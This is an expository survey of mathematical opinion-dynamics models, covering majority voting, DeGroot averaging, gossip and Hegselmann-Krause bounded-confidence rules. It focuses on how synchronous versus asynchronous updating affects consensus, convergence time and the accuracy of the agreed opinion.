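A manipulator needs to know people's opinions to choose a misleading order, but a random order can also mislead a group if people begin by saying nothing. In *Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks*, Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2014) studied agents who each receive an independent private signal about a yes-or-no question. Each signal is right with probability ½ + δ, where δ > 0. At each step, one agent chosen at random announces the majority opinion among its neighbours' announcements so far, or its own signal if there is a tie or no neighbour has spoken.

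These announcements always settle. The proof uses a total that gives one point to every agent who is silent or whose announcement differs from its signal, and two points to every link whose ends disagree or have not both spoken. With n agents and m links, the total starts at n + 2m. An agent who follows a majority away from its own signal adds at most one point but removes at least two from its links. An agent who changes in a tie returns to its own signal, which removes one point. Every change, including a first announcement, therefore lowers the total by at least one point, so there can be at most n + 2m changes. These take at most n² + 2nm random picks on average.

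If everyone is linked to everyone, the whole group copies the first speaker. The second speaker has only that one opinion to follow, the third sees two agreeing opinions, and so on. If signals are right 60% of the time, the consensus is right 60% of the time, however large the group is.

Synchronous updating does far better here. In the first round, agents have heard nothing, so they all announce their own signals. In the second, they adopt the majority opinion, which is right about 98% of the time with 101 agents and the same signal accuracy. Updating one at a time does worse because no agent has announced a signal before it begins. If all agents first announced their signals and then revised their opinions one at a time, they would reach the same consensus as in the synchronous case.

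A random order does not make any single agent less reliable. Feldman and colleagues use a theorem from *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks* (Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz, 2012), which implies that any agent who has spoken is right with probability at least ½ + δ, as long as the order does not depend on the signals. But the agents may all be wrong together. Whether a group benefits from its size depends on how many agents speak independently before they start influencing one another.

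In a star, every other agent is linked only to the centre, and many of them usually announce their own signals before the centre first speaks. The centre then announces their majority opinion, and everyone eventually adopts it. With 1,000 agents around the centre and signals that are right 60% of the time, the consensus is wrong only about 1.2% of the time.

A ring usually ends with a correct majority but no consensus. If two neighbours have the same signal and both speak before the agents on either side of them, they keep each other's opinion fixed forever. Any given pair of neighbours meets both conditions with probability at least 1/12, so a large ring almost certainly contains such pairs holding each opinion.

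The main theorem of Feldman and colleagues covers networks in which nobody has more than d neighbours and no large part is poorly connected to the rest. The limit on neighbours keeps early announcements mostly independent, which produces a correct majority, and the good connections then spread the majority opinion to everyone. As the network grows, the probability of a correct consensus tends to one. For signals that are right 60% of the time, the connectivity condition requires some agents to have roughly 3,600 neighbours or more, so the theorem applies only to very large networks.

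A low average number of neighbours is not enough to prevent a wrong consensus. Feldman and colleagues describe a core of agents all linked to one another, each with a few followers. If the core has 200 times as many members as each member has followers, agents have about 200 neighbours on average, however large the network is. But the first core member to speak has usually heard from none of its followers, so it announces its own signal. Each later core member has usually heard from more core members than followers, so the whole core often copies the first member's opinion. If each signal is correct with probability 60%, everyone ends up wrong with probability at least 13%.

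In *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics on Binomial Random Graphs*, Mohan and Prałat (2024) later extended these results to random networks, in which each pair of agents is linked with the same probability p. They showed that a correct consensus is almost certain if the network is at least dense enough to be connected but p still tends to zero as the group grows. Such a network becomes connected when agents average slightly more than ln n links, or about nine for 10,000 agents. Well above that level, everyone is right as soon as the last agent has spoken, after about n ln n picks.

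If the link probability p stays constant as the group grows, herding returns. With p = ½, there is about a 29% chance that every new speaker is linked to at least one earlier speaker, however large the group is. When this happens, everyone copies the first speaker, so if signals are right 60% of the time, the group agrees on the wrong answer at least 11% of the time. Mohan and Prałat left open whether dense random networks almost always reach some consensus. They also report that synchronous updating very probably leads to a correct consensus on random networks, including dense ones.

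### How much early information survives

When everyone copies the first speaker, the other signals are lost. A network retains information if an observer who sees only the final opinions can work out the right answer by any method, not just by counting them. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) defines this for a sequence of growing networks, where the observer's probability of error must tend to zero as the networks grow. In this setting, all agents start by stating their signals.

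On a square grid where agents also count their own opinion, a two-by-two block of agents who agree never changes, because three of the five votes each member counts come from the block. If each agent's initial opinion is right with probability 60%, a given block starts entirely right with probability 13% and entirely wrong with probability 2.6%. A large grid almost always starts with blocks of both kinds, and they survive under any update schedule, so the grid almost never reaches consensus.

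*Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information* proves a more general result using the earlier energy function that gives links less weight the farther they are from a chosen agent. Each time that agent changes its opinion, the energy falls by at least a fixed amount. When agents update one at a time, this limits the agent's changes to twice the synchronous bound given earlier for infinite networks.

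If everyone within a large enough distance of the agent agrees with it, the agent keeps its opinion forever. Only links farther away can still lose energy, and they have too little for the agent to change even once. On the grid, the theorem requires agreement within 22 steps, which covers 1,013 agents, although a block of four agreeing agents is enough. The theorem also applies to networks without such blocks.

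The paper uses these bounds to show that information survives under both synchronous and single updates. On an infinite network, the observer can recover the right answer with certainty if the number of agents at a given distance grows slowly enough and the agents occupy only finitely many kinds of position. For large finite networks with similar limits on growth and on the number of neighbours, the result also requires sufficiently accurate signals. The paper conjectures that a limit on neighbours alone is enough, however weak the signals.

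Some such limit is necessary. Berger built arbitrarily large networks in which 18 agents who start with the same opinion bring everyone to that opinion under synchronous updating. If each agent independently starts with the correct opinion with probability 60%, all 18 start out wrong with probability of about 7 in 100 million, and this probability does not shrink as the network grows.

### Recommendations from a social media platform

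Outside influence can also keep a group from agreeing. In *On the Impact of Social Media Recommendations on Opinion Consensus*, opinions are evenly spaced numbers from −1 to 1. A platform recommends to each agent whichever of −1, 0 and 1 is closest to the agent's current opinion, choosing 0 in a tie. The agent then takes a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions and this recommendation, and adopts the nearest permitted opinion.

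Links are mutual, and the earlier result that single updates always settle in this model comes from the energy function

Φ(x) = Σᵢ b(xᵢ − s(xᵢ))² + Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where b is the platform's weight, s(xᵢ) is what it shows agent i, and the second sum counts each link once. An agent's new opinion lowers its own share of Φ while the recommendation stays the same. The platform may then show something different, but only if it is closer to the new opinion, so Φ falls further.

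Under synchronous updating, the model can cycle like the copying pair. Suppose two agents start at −1 and 1, allowed opinions are spaced 0.5 apart, the link between the agents has weight 10 and the platform has weight 1. The first agent's average is (10 − 1)/11 ≈ 0.82, so it moves to 1, the nearest allowed opinion, while the second moves to −1. They keep swapping opinions forever.

As in majority voting with unequal weights, the number of one-agent updates before opinions settle can grow exponentially with the number of agents if some links weigh exponentially more than others. If the weights are not too large and have a limited number of decimal places, it grows at most in proportion to the square of the number of agents.

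The paper then asks whether two camps will agree when each starts with a single opinion. Let h be the total weight agents give their own camp divided by the weight they give the other. Let g be the spacing between opinions. If the camps start on opposite sides, both beyond ½ in size, synchronous updating cannot lead to consensus when the platform's weight, relative to that of the other camp, exceeds

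(3 + g − gh)/(1 − g).

When permitted opinions are 0.25 apart and both camps have equal weight, this limit is 4. If agents give their own camp at least ten times as much weight as the other, the camps cannot agree whatever the platform's weight. This is partly because of rounding. Without the platform, an agent at 0.25 whose opponents are at −1 has an average of about 0.14, which rounds back to 0.25, so the agent's opinion doesn't change.

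The simulations also covered random networks of 100 agents and samples of two real networks, one from Facebook with 4,039 people and one from the music site Last.fm with 7,624. With camps on opposite sides, consensus usually became less likely as the platform's weight or the preference for one's own camp increased. The likelihood dropped sharply once the camps' average starting opinions exceeded ½ in absolute value. When the starting opinions could overlap, the real networks almost always reached consensus, whatever the weights.

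Updating one agent at a time, chosen at random from those who wanted to change, produced very similar trends. In these simulations, "consensus" meant that the two camps' average opinions rounded to the same permitted value, so individuals could still disagree. The results suggest that the timing of updates has little effect on whether the camps end up close together, though it can decide whether opinions settle at all.

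## Averaging numerical opinions

Unlike agents who choose between two restaurants, agents who estimate a price or a probability can compromise. If they repeatedly average one another's numbers, they can still cycle under synchronous updating, but giving any positive weight to their own opinions prevents this. Updating at random moments also prevents cycling, but the number they agree on then depends on chance. Numerical opinions may approach a limit without reaching it, so here they converge if each agent's opinion approaches a fixed value, and reach consensus if these values are all the same.

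### The DeGroot rule

Under the DeGroot rule, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it listens to, which may include its own. Agent i gives agent j's opinion a fixed weight wᵢⱼ, which is zero or positive, and i's weights add up to 1:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t).

If W is the matrix with entries wᵢⱼ, a synchronous step is x(t+1) = Wx(t), so the profile after t steps is Wᵗx(0).

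Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the averaging rule to the social psychologist John French, who wanted to measure how much power each member has over a group's opinion. The statistician Morris DeGroot later proposed the general version as a way for experts to combine their probability estimates. In French's version, every agent takes the plain average of its own opinion and those it sees. Suppose Ana and Carl each see only Ben's opinion, and Ben sees both of theirs. If Ana starts at 10, Ben at 20 and Carl at 60, they converge to 200/7, or about 28.6, because Ben's starting opinion counts for 3/7 of the result and the other two for 2/7 each.

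These shares are the agents' social power. In general, social power is a list of shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy pⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢⱼ for every agent j. A synchronous step therefore leaves Σ pᵢxᵢ unchanged, so any consensus must equal this value. If links are mutual and agents take the plain average of their neighbours' opinions, an agent's social power is proportional to its number of neighbours.

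### When synchronous averaging converges

An average lies between the lowest and highest numbers averaged, so the spread of opinions (the highest minus the lowest) can never grow. Whether the spread shrinks to zero depends on who listens to whom.

Call a group closed if its members all influence one another, at least indirectly, and listen to nobody outside. A closed group is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all its influence loops. A positive self-weight counts as a loop of length one, so a single member who gives its own opinion some weight makes its group aperiodic. Proskurnikov and Tempo state the exact conditions for synchronous updating:

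- Opinions converge from every starting profile exactly when every closed group is aperiodic.
- They reach consensus from every starting profile exactly when there is only one closed group and it is aperiodic.

In an aperiodic closed group of n agents, some power Wᵏ has only positive entries. If the smallest of these is δ, each starting opinion has a weight of at least δ in every agent's opinion after k steps. These opinions can differ only in how they distribute the remaining weight, 1 − nδ, so every k steps the spread of opinions falls to at most 1 − nδ times its previous size.

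If the greatest common divisor h of the loop lengths is greater than 1, the group splits into h classes arranged in a cycle, and agents in each class listen only to the next class. Each starting opinion then affects only one class at a time, so there are h separate averaging processes. Each process approaches its own value, and the agents keep cycling through these values. When all links are mutual, going to a neighbour and back is a loop of length two, so h can only be 1 or 2. It is 2 exactly when the network is bipartite (the agents form two groups, with links only between them) and no agent gives weight to its own opinion. The voter model can also alternate forever on such networks.

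Agents outside the closed groups cannot cause cycles on their own. For example, if Ana and Ben each give the other's opinion a weight of 0.9 and Carl's a weight of 0.1, and Carl listens only to himself, Ana and Ben both converge to Carl's opinion. If there are two closed groups, the groups generally converge to different values, and everyone else converges to a mixture of the two. For example, if Ana and Carl never change their opinions and Ben averages all three, Ben's opinion converges to the midpoint between theirs, with the distance shrinking by two-thirds at each step.

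### Two agents who swap numbers

If Ana and Ben copy each other's numbers synchronously, they swap them forever, as they did with restaurants. Now give each a self-weight of 0.1, so that Ana's next opinion is 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ and Ben's is 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂. Subtracting one from the other shows what happens to the gap:

x₁(t+1) − x₂(t+1) = −0.8 (x₁(t) − x₂(t)).

| Round | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
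| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.244 | 0.512 |

The two opinions still change places in every round, but the difference between them shrinks to 0.8 of its size each time, and both approach 0.5. With a self-weight of s, each round multiplies the difference by 2s − 1, so the opinions agree after one round if s = ½ and stop changing places if s is larger.

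If Ana and Ben update one at a time, each update multiplies the gap between their opinions by the self-weight. With a self-weight of 0.1, the gap falls to 0.01 once each has updated, whereas synchronous updating takes 21 rounds to bring it below 0.01. If they keep taking turns, they agree on a value close to the starting opinion of whoever moved second, which is about 0.91 if Ana goes first and about 0.09 if Ben does.

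### Averaging at random moments

In *The Asynchronous DeGroot Dynamics*, Elboim, Peres and Peretz (2022) gave each agent an independent random clock that rings once per unit of time on average. When the clock rings, the agent replaces its opinion with the weighted average of the opinions it listens to. If every agent influences every other, at least indirectly, opinions converge to consensus with probability one, even on networks where synchronous updating cycles.

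To see why, choose any agent, say Ana, and let w be the smallest positive weight in the matrix. Suppose everyone except Ana updates once. The first to update listens to Ana, and each later one listens to Ana or to someone who has already updated. The first agent's new opinion gives Ana's a share of at least w, the second's at least w², and so on. Afterwards, every opinion contains a share of at least wⁿ⁻¹ from Ana's, so the spread is at most 1 − wⁿ⁻¹ of its former size. With probability one, random clocks produce this order infinitely often, and no other update can widen the spread.

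Updating agents one at a time in a fixed order does not guarantee convergence. Copying one agent is a special case of averaging, and agents who copy in a one-way ring can cycle forever if they update in certain orders. However, if links are mutual and each agent takes the plain average of its neighbours' opinions, single updates lead to consensus in any order that updates every agent infinitely often. This is partly because the sum of the squared differences across all links acts as an energy function. When agent i moves to the average of its dᵢ neighbours, this sum falls by dᵢ times the square of i's change. Geometrically, each update is a perpendicular projection, and Amemiya and Ando proved in 1965 that such projections converge in any order that repeats each of them infinitely often.

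Random timing makes the consensus value random. Each update leaves the average weighted by social power unchanged in expectation, by the same calculation as in the voter model, but a single update can raise or lower it. If Ana and Ben give their own opinions no weight, they both end up at 0 or both at 1, each with probability ½, so the expected consensus is 0.5.

In larger networks with mutual links and plain averages, the randomness may largely cancel out. Elboim and colleagues proved that if starting opinions lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the consensus value is at most the largest number of neighbours any agent has, divided by the number of links. For a ring of 1,000 agents, this bound is 0.002, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.045.

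On a star, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. Suppose the centre starts with 0 and everyone else with 1. The number of outer agents who copy the centre before it first updates is equally likely to be any number from zero to all of them. The centre then adopts the average of the outer opinions, which is also the expected consensus from then on. The standard deviation of the consensus is therefore at least 0.29 for a star of any size.

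Random update times make the consensus less accurate, even where their effects mostly cancel out. Suppose each of n people has the same number of neighbours, and their starting opinions are independent estimates of some quantity, each with variance σ². If synchronous averaging converges, the consensus has variance σ²/n. Under random clocks, the bounds proved by Elboim and colleagues give a variance of exactly 2σ²/n, so an asynchronous group is only as accurate as a synchronous group of half its size.

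One-way influence can make the consensus much more variable. In a one-way copying ring, each update only copies an existing opinion. If half the agents start at 0 and half at 1, the consensus is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its variance is ¼ however many agents there are. If each agent instead has a self-weight of at least δ, the variance is at most the largest social power times the variance of the starting opinions, divided by δ. For a ring of 1,000 agents with the same starting opinions and self-weights of 0.1, the standard deviation of the consensus is at most 0.05.

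### How long agreement takes

Exact consensus may take forever, so Elboim and colleagues measured the time until the spread is at most some small number ε. For mutual links, plain averages and arbitrary starting opinions between 0 and 1, they proved that the expected time is at most

4Δn²⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉,

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If everybody has the same number of neighbours, 3 can replace Δ. One unit of time contains n single updates on average, so the number of updates is n times larger.

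A second bound depends on the network's relaxation time, which measures how long a random walk on the network takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. Gan (2026), in *Consensus time for asynchronous ℓᵖ relaxation*, restates this result in single updates. From the worst starting profile, the number of updates needed to bring the spread below a fixed level is at least a constant times n multiplied by the relaxation time, and at most about log n times more. The number can reach the order of n⁴, for example when a long chain joins two large groups whose members all listen to one another. On an expander, a network where every group with at most half of the link ends has a substantial share of its links to agents outside the group, the number is only of order n log n, which is about how many updates it takes for every agent to update at least once.

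The worst-case convergence time depends on the kind of average agents use. Suppose the updating agent picks the number x that minimises Σ |x − xⱼ|ᵖ over its neighbours. With p = 2 this is the ordinary average, and a larger p gives distant opinions more weight. Amir, Nazarov and Peres proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst case over all networks of n agents grows like n to the power max{2p/(p−1), 3}. The exponent is 4 for ordinary averaging and 3 for every p ≥ 3. Gan showed that on any given network, choosing p above 2 slows the worst case by at most a constant times a logarithmic factor. On expanders, the worst case remains of order n log n for every fixed p > 1.

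The slow cases need special starting profiles. If the starting opinions are independent random numbers with the same distribution, and nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours, Elboim and colleagues proved that large groups need at most

(log n / ε)ᶜ

units of time, for some constant C that is the same for all such networks. Each agent only has to average over enough nearby opinions to get close to the overall mean, and information need not cross the network. On a ring, an agent's opinion after time t mixes roughly √t starting opinions, and bringing all n agents within ε takes a time of at least order (log n)²/ε⁴. Two stars joined by a chain show that the limit on neighbours matters. Each centre keeps a large share of its own starting opinion circulating around it, so the time grows at least like n² even from random starting opinions.

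Averaging can take exponential time when links are one-way. Elboim and colleagues describe agents in a line, where each agent in the left half listens to two agents on its left and one on its right, and each agent in the right half listens to one on its left and two on its right. The left half starts with opinion 0 and the right half with 1. Opinions flow mainly from the ends towards the middle, so the two ends have little influence on each other. As a result, the expected time until the spread falls to ½ grows exponentially with the length of the line. Synchronous averaging is also exponentially slow on this network. The time is again at most polynomial if every agent has as many listeners as agents it listens to, as in a one-way ring.

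On an infinite network with a limit on how many neighbours each agent has, if the starting opinions are drawn independently from one distribution, every opinion converges to that distribution's mean. Convergence can fail for other starting opinions. For example, on an infinite line where ever longer alternating stretches of 0s and 1s surround a central agent, that agent's expected opinion keeps swinging between values near 0 and near 1 as farther stretches influence it.

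### Outdated information and negative weights

So far we have assumed that agents see everyone's current opinion when they update. But messages may arrive late, a problem that Chazan and Miranker studied in 1969 for computers that share the work of solving linear equations. Such computers can save time by not waiting for one another. Szyld (2026), in *Provable Convergence rate for Asynchronous methods via Randomized Gauss-Seidel*, reports that an asynchronous calculation of the gravitational potential around the Chicxulub crater in Mexico took 22% as long as a synchronous one.

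Chazan and Miranker's theorem covers rules of the form x = Tx + c, where the weights in T may be negative and need not add up to 1. Any number of agents may update at a time, and they may use old information. There are only two conditions: the schedule is fair, and newer information eventually replaces any old message. As Chow, Frommer and Szyld (2020), in *Asynchronous Richardson iterations*, state the result, opinions converge from every start under all such schedules if and only if

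ρ(|T|) < 1.

Here |T| is T with all minus signs removed, and the spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value of a matrix's eigenvalues. Synchronous updating needs only ρ(T) < 1 to converge, a weaker condition because ρ(T) is never larger than ρ(|T|).

The condition ρ(|T|) < 1 is sufficient because it keeps the opinions within boxes that shrink around their final values. If it holds, there are positive numbers vᵢ and a factor α < 1 with Σⱼ |tᵢⱼ|vⱼ ≤ αvᵢ for every i. Suppose each agent i is within Cvᵢ of its final value. When agent i updates, its new opinion is within αCvᵢ, even if it combines one agent's old opinion with another's new one, because each of these is within its own bound. Once every agent has updated and the older opinions are no longer used, all opinions lie in the smaller box, and the same argument applies again. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *Parallel and distributed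 iterative algorithms*, present a general theorem by Bertsekas that extends this to any rule, linear or not, for which such a sequence of boxes exists.

DeGroot averaging lies exactly on the boundary because its weights are nonnegative and each row sums to 1, so |W| = W and ρ(W) = 1. The boxes do not shrink, and there is no single profile for them to shrink to, since every consensus is stable.

Two agents with a self-weight of ½ can fail to converge if they use outdated opinions for longer and longer periods. Ana starts at 0 and Ben at 1, and they update simultaneously. Throughout each phase, each uses their own current opinion and the opinion the other held when the phase began. The first phase has two updates, and each later phase has one more than the last. In the first phase, Ana goes from 0 to ½ to ¾, while Ben goes from 1 to ½ to ¼. They agree after the first update, but each still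 uses the other's old opinion, so they move past each other. The gap between them is 0.5 at the end of the first phase and 0.375 at the end of the second, and it never falls below 0.28 at the end of any later phase. They swap sides in every phase and never converge, even though newer messages always replace old ones eventually.

A limit on delays prevents this. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a schedule partially asynchronous if, for some fixed B, every agent updates at least once in any B steps, no information is B or more steps old, and agents always know their own current opinion. Tsitsiklis proved in the 1980s that averaging leads to consensus under every such schedule, however large B is, if every agent gives its own opinion positive weight and influences every other agent, at least indirectly.

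Without the requirement that agents know their own current opinion, opinions can cycle. Suppose Ana and Ben again start at 0 and 1 with self-weights of ½. Ana updates first, which gives (½, 1). Ben then updates using the starting profile, which gives (½, ½). From then on, they agree and both update at every step, using the profile one step before the current one. They first use (½, 1), which moves both to ¾, and then (½, ½), which moves both back to ½. Their shared opinion alternates between these two values forever.

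The boundary case also arises in PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. *Asynchronous iterative computations with Web information retrieval structures* describes a version whose matrix has a spectral radius of one. The asynchronous calculation still converges to the correct ranking scores, up to a common factor that is easy to remove. The paper warns that some researchers have wrongly treated a spectral radius below one as necessary for asynchronous convergence.

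Negative weights can make the choice of schedule decisive. Suppose opinions run from negative (against) to positive (in favour), and Ben is drawn away from Ana while she is drawn towards him:

x₁ ← 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂,  x₂ ← 0.5x₂ − 0.6x₁.

Under synchronous updating, x₁² + x₂² falls to 0.61 of its value in each round because the x₁x₂ terms cancel, so both opinions converge to 0. However, the matrix of the weights' absolute values has spectral radius 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the opinions fail to converge under some permitted schedule.

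One such schedule uses no outdated information. If Ana updates many times in a row while Ben waits, she approaches 1.2 times his opinion. If Ben then does the same, he approaches −1.2 times her new opinion. If Ana starts at 0, Ben starts at 1, and each makes five updates per turn, Ana moves to 1.16, Ben to −1.32, Ana to −1.50 and Ben to 1.70. Their opinions keep growing in size without limit.

If they take turns updating, their opinions converge to 0. If one of them is picked at random for each update, the expected value of x₁² + x₂² falls to 0.805 of its previous value with each update, so their opinions converge with probability one. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence under the worst schedule, but may be little guide to what happens under a typical one. Chow and colleagues found the same gap in practice with a faster method of solving linear equations. The best settings for synchronous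 updating lie outside the range where they could prove asynchronous convergence, but the asynchronous version may still converge with those settings.

The classical theorems also give no rate of convergence. For single updates in random order, Szyld and Andreas Frommer proved a minimum rate at which the expected error shrinks. They could guarantee only the same rate for a schedule that always updates the component with the largest remaining error, which takes more work per update.

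### Agents attached to their starting opinions

DeGroot averaging predicts consensus in almost any well-connected group, which real groups often fail to reach. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen explained lasting disagreement by assuming that people remain partly attached to their starting opinions. In their model,

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ)xᵢ(0),

where λᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how open agent i is to influence. With λᵢ = 1 for everyone, this is the DeGroot rule.

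If agent i is even slightly attached, its weights on current opinions add up to λᵢ, which is less than 1. If every agent is attached or listens, at least indirectly, to someone who is, the matrix of weights λᵢwᵢⱼ has a spectral radius below one. None of its entries is negative, so the asynchronous theorem applies. Opinions converge to the same profile whether agents update together, in turn or from outdated messages, even on periodic networks.

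Ana and Ben again copy each other, but each now puts a weight of 0.1 on their starting opinion (0 for Ana, 1 for Ben) instead of their current one. Their stable opinions satisfy x₁ = 0.9x₂ and x₂ = 0.9x₁ + 0.1, so Ana ends at about 0.47 and Ben at about 0.53. Their disagreement lasts, and their final opinions do not depend on the schedule, unlike the consensus value they reached with a self-weight of 0.1.

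### Listening to one random neighbour

In gossip models, each interaction involves only two agents, whereas an updating agent in the models so far takes account of everyone it listens to. In a version analysed by Boyd, Ghosh, Prabhakar and Shah, a random pair of neighbours meet and both adopt the average of their opinions. The opinions converge, and because their sum never changes, the consensus is exactly the average of the starting opinions. If only one agent in each pair updates, the sum can change, and the consensus depends on chance.

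Under gossip, opinions no longer settle when agents are attached to different starting opinions. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) considers simultaneous communication a significant limitation of the Friedkin–Johnsen model and has agents meet in pairs instead. When an agent hears a neighbour's opinion, it adopts a weighted average of that opinion, its current opinion and its starting opinion. All other agents keep their current opinions.

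Suppose Ben listens to Ana, whose opinion is always 0, and Carl, whose opinion is always 1. If he adopts the average of their opinions whenever he updates, he moves to ½ and stays there. If he instead hears one of them at random each time and moves halfway towards that person's opinion, he goes from ½ to ¼ or ¾. Every later meeting moves him again, because he never reaches 0 or 1 and so never fully agrees with the person he hears. In the long run, his opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

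His average opinion over time does settle at ½. *Gossips and Prejudices* (2013) proves this kind of result for the gossip version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. With suitable weights, the expected opinions follow the original model, and each agent's average over time converges to the limit of that agent's expected opinion. *Ergodic Randomized Algorithms and Dynamics over Networks* (2013) shows in simulations that opinions keep fluctuating while their time averages approach the synchronous model's final opinions. *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* (2018) extends the result to random groups of agents who update together, provided every agent is attached or listens, directly or indirectly, to someone who is.

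In these models, opinions keep moving because each agent hears one random neighbour at a time, not because agents update at random times. Different neighbours pull an agent towards different values, and no profile of opinions is stable under every possible meeting. Agents who average everyone they listen to still converge when they update at random times, because all their updates leave the same profile unchanged.

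Smaller steps reduce the fluctuations but do not remove them. If Ben moves a fraction h of the way towards whoever he hears, the long-run variance of his opinion is h/(4(2 − h)). The standard deviation is 0.5 if he simply copies them, 0.29 if he moves halfway and 0.11 if he moves a tenth of the way. A single measurement of his opinion may therefore be far from ½, even after he has heard Ana and Carl thousands of times.

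## Listening only to similar opinions

Under DeGroot averaging, an agent listens to the same people however much their opinions differ from its own. In bounded-confidence models, agents ignore opinions that are too far from their own, so the people they listen to change as opinions move. A group can then split permanently even if everyone can see everyone else's opinion. If all agents tolerate the same amount of difference, opinions converge whether agents update together or one at a time in random order, though one-at-a-time updates never reach the final values exactly. If tolerances differ, opinions can cycle forever.

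### The Hegselmann–Krause and Deffuant rules

Under the rule that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, every agent has a confidence bound ε. When it updates, it adopts the plain average of all opinions within ε of its own, including its own:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/|Nᵢ(t)|) Σ xⱼ(t), summed over Nᵢ(t) = {j : |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε}.

In the simplest version, every agent can see every other and ε is the same for all. A profile is then stable exactly when any two opinions are either equal or more than ε apart. Otherwise, some agents disagree with someone within ε of them. The lowest of these agents hears a higher opinion but no lower one, so it moves up.

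Under the Deffuant rule, also known as the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, two agents are picked at random, and if their opinions are within ε of each other, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other. Otherwise neither opinion changes. With μ = ½ they meet at the midpoint. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) describes the rule as the gossip version of the Hegselmann–Krause rule. The pair's average opinion never changes, but the size of the steps can affect the outcome. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics: Statistical physics and beyond*, report that when opinions move quickly, intermediate opinions disappear early and many agents get stuck in extreme clusters.

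Timing can also decide whether a group agrees. Suppose ε = 1, Ana starts at 0, Ben at 1, and Carl and Dana at 1.9, and all follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule. Under synchronous updating, Ana moves to 0.5, Ben to 1.2, and Carl and Dana to 1.6. After a second round all four are within range of one another, and they all reach about 1.25 in the third. If Ben updates alone first, he also moves to 1.2, but Ana is still at 0 and has nobody within range. The other three can never go below 1.2, so the split is permanent. If the four take turns in alphabetical order, Ana moves to 0.5 before Ben moves away, and the group converges to a single opinion.

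### Why single updates never quite finish

If Ana is at 0 and Ben at 1, within each other's range, the rule gives each of them a self-weight of ½. As with fixed weights, they agree after one synchronous step, but if they take turns, each update only halves the gap. The gap is about a millionth after 20 updates and never reaches zero. Their opinions approach ⅔ if Ana goes first and ⅓ if Ben does.

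Etesami and Başar (2014) point out in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Hegselmann-Krause Model for Opinion Dynamics in Finite Dimensions* that the same is true of larger groups. If the starting profile is not stable, updating one agent at a time never reaches a stable one, whatever the order. To make the profile stable, the last agent to move would have to adopt the opinion of the agents it hears, but its average still includes its own old opinion, so it moves only part of the way. If it hears two camps, it lands between them, still within range of at least one.

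Researchers therefore ask how long a group takes to become nearly stable. *How friends and non-determinism affect opinion dynamics* (Bhattacharyya and Shiragur, 2015) introduced the criterion that any two agents who influence each other differ by at most δ. *Asynchronous Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Berenbrink, Hoefer and colleagues, 2022) calls this δ-stability. Etesami and Başar instead require clusters less than δ wide and more than ε apart. If everyone can see everyone and δ is at most ε/2, the two definitions are essentially the same. Suppose Ana and Ben differ by at most δ, and so do Ben and Carl. Then Ana and Carl differ by at most ε, so they influence each other and must also differ by at most δ. In a social network where Ana and Carl have no link, a long chain of agents can be δ-stable although its ends are far apart.

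### Convergence times when everyone can see everyone

Under synchronous updating, opinions eventually stop changing altogether because agents who hear the same people compute the same average. Once all members of a cluster are within range of one another, one more round makes them agree. *On the Convergence of the Hegselmann-Krause System* (2012) proves that n agents with opinions on a single scale need at most order n³ rounds. Wedin and Hegarty (2014), in *A quadratic lower bound for the convergence rate*, showed that some groups need order n². For opinions on several issues at once, the best upper bound that Berenbrink and colleagues cite is Anders Martinsson's, which is order n⁴.

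For single updates in random order, Etesami and Başar proved that the expected number of updates before the group is nearly stable is at most 2n⁹(ε/δ)². Berenbrink and colleagues reduced this to order

n⁵ + n³(ε/δ)².

The n⁵ term covers the updates made while some agents who influence each other are still more than ε/2 apart. At all other times, all agents in a cluster influence one another, and their opinions converge faster. If n updates count as one round, the n⁵ term corresponds to about n⁴ rounds, but this is an upper bound and the true time may be much shorter.

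### Convergence on a social network

On a social network, agents influence each other only if they are linked and their opinions differ by at most ε. Agents with the same opinion may then hear different people, and synchronous updating is no longer guaranteed to finish in a finite number of rounds. Suppose Ben is linked to Ana and Carl, who are not linked to each other, and ε = 1. Ana and Carl start at 1 and Ben at 0. After one round Ana and Carl are at ½ and Ben is at ⅔, and after two they are at 7/12 and he is at 5/9. In every round Ben's opinion moves to the other side of theirs and the gap shrinks to a sixth of its size, but it never closes.

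*On the Convergence Properties of Social Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics* (Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri, 2019) shows that synchronously updated opinions always approach a limit when links are mutual and all agents have the same bound. But if at least one pair of agents is not linked, and random starting opinions can fall anywhere, the expected time until movement stops is infinite. This is because there is a positive probability that all agents start within the bound of one another. Their weights then never change, and from almost all such starts, opinions approach consensus without reaching it. This endless movement is not a cycle, since no opinion profile ever repeats.

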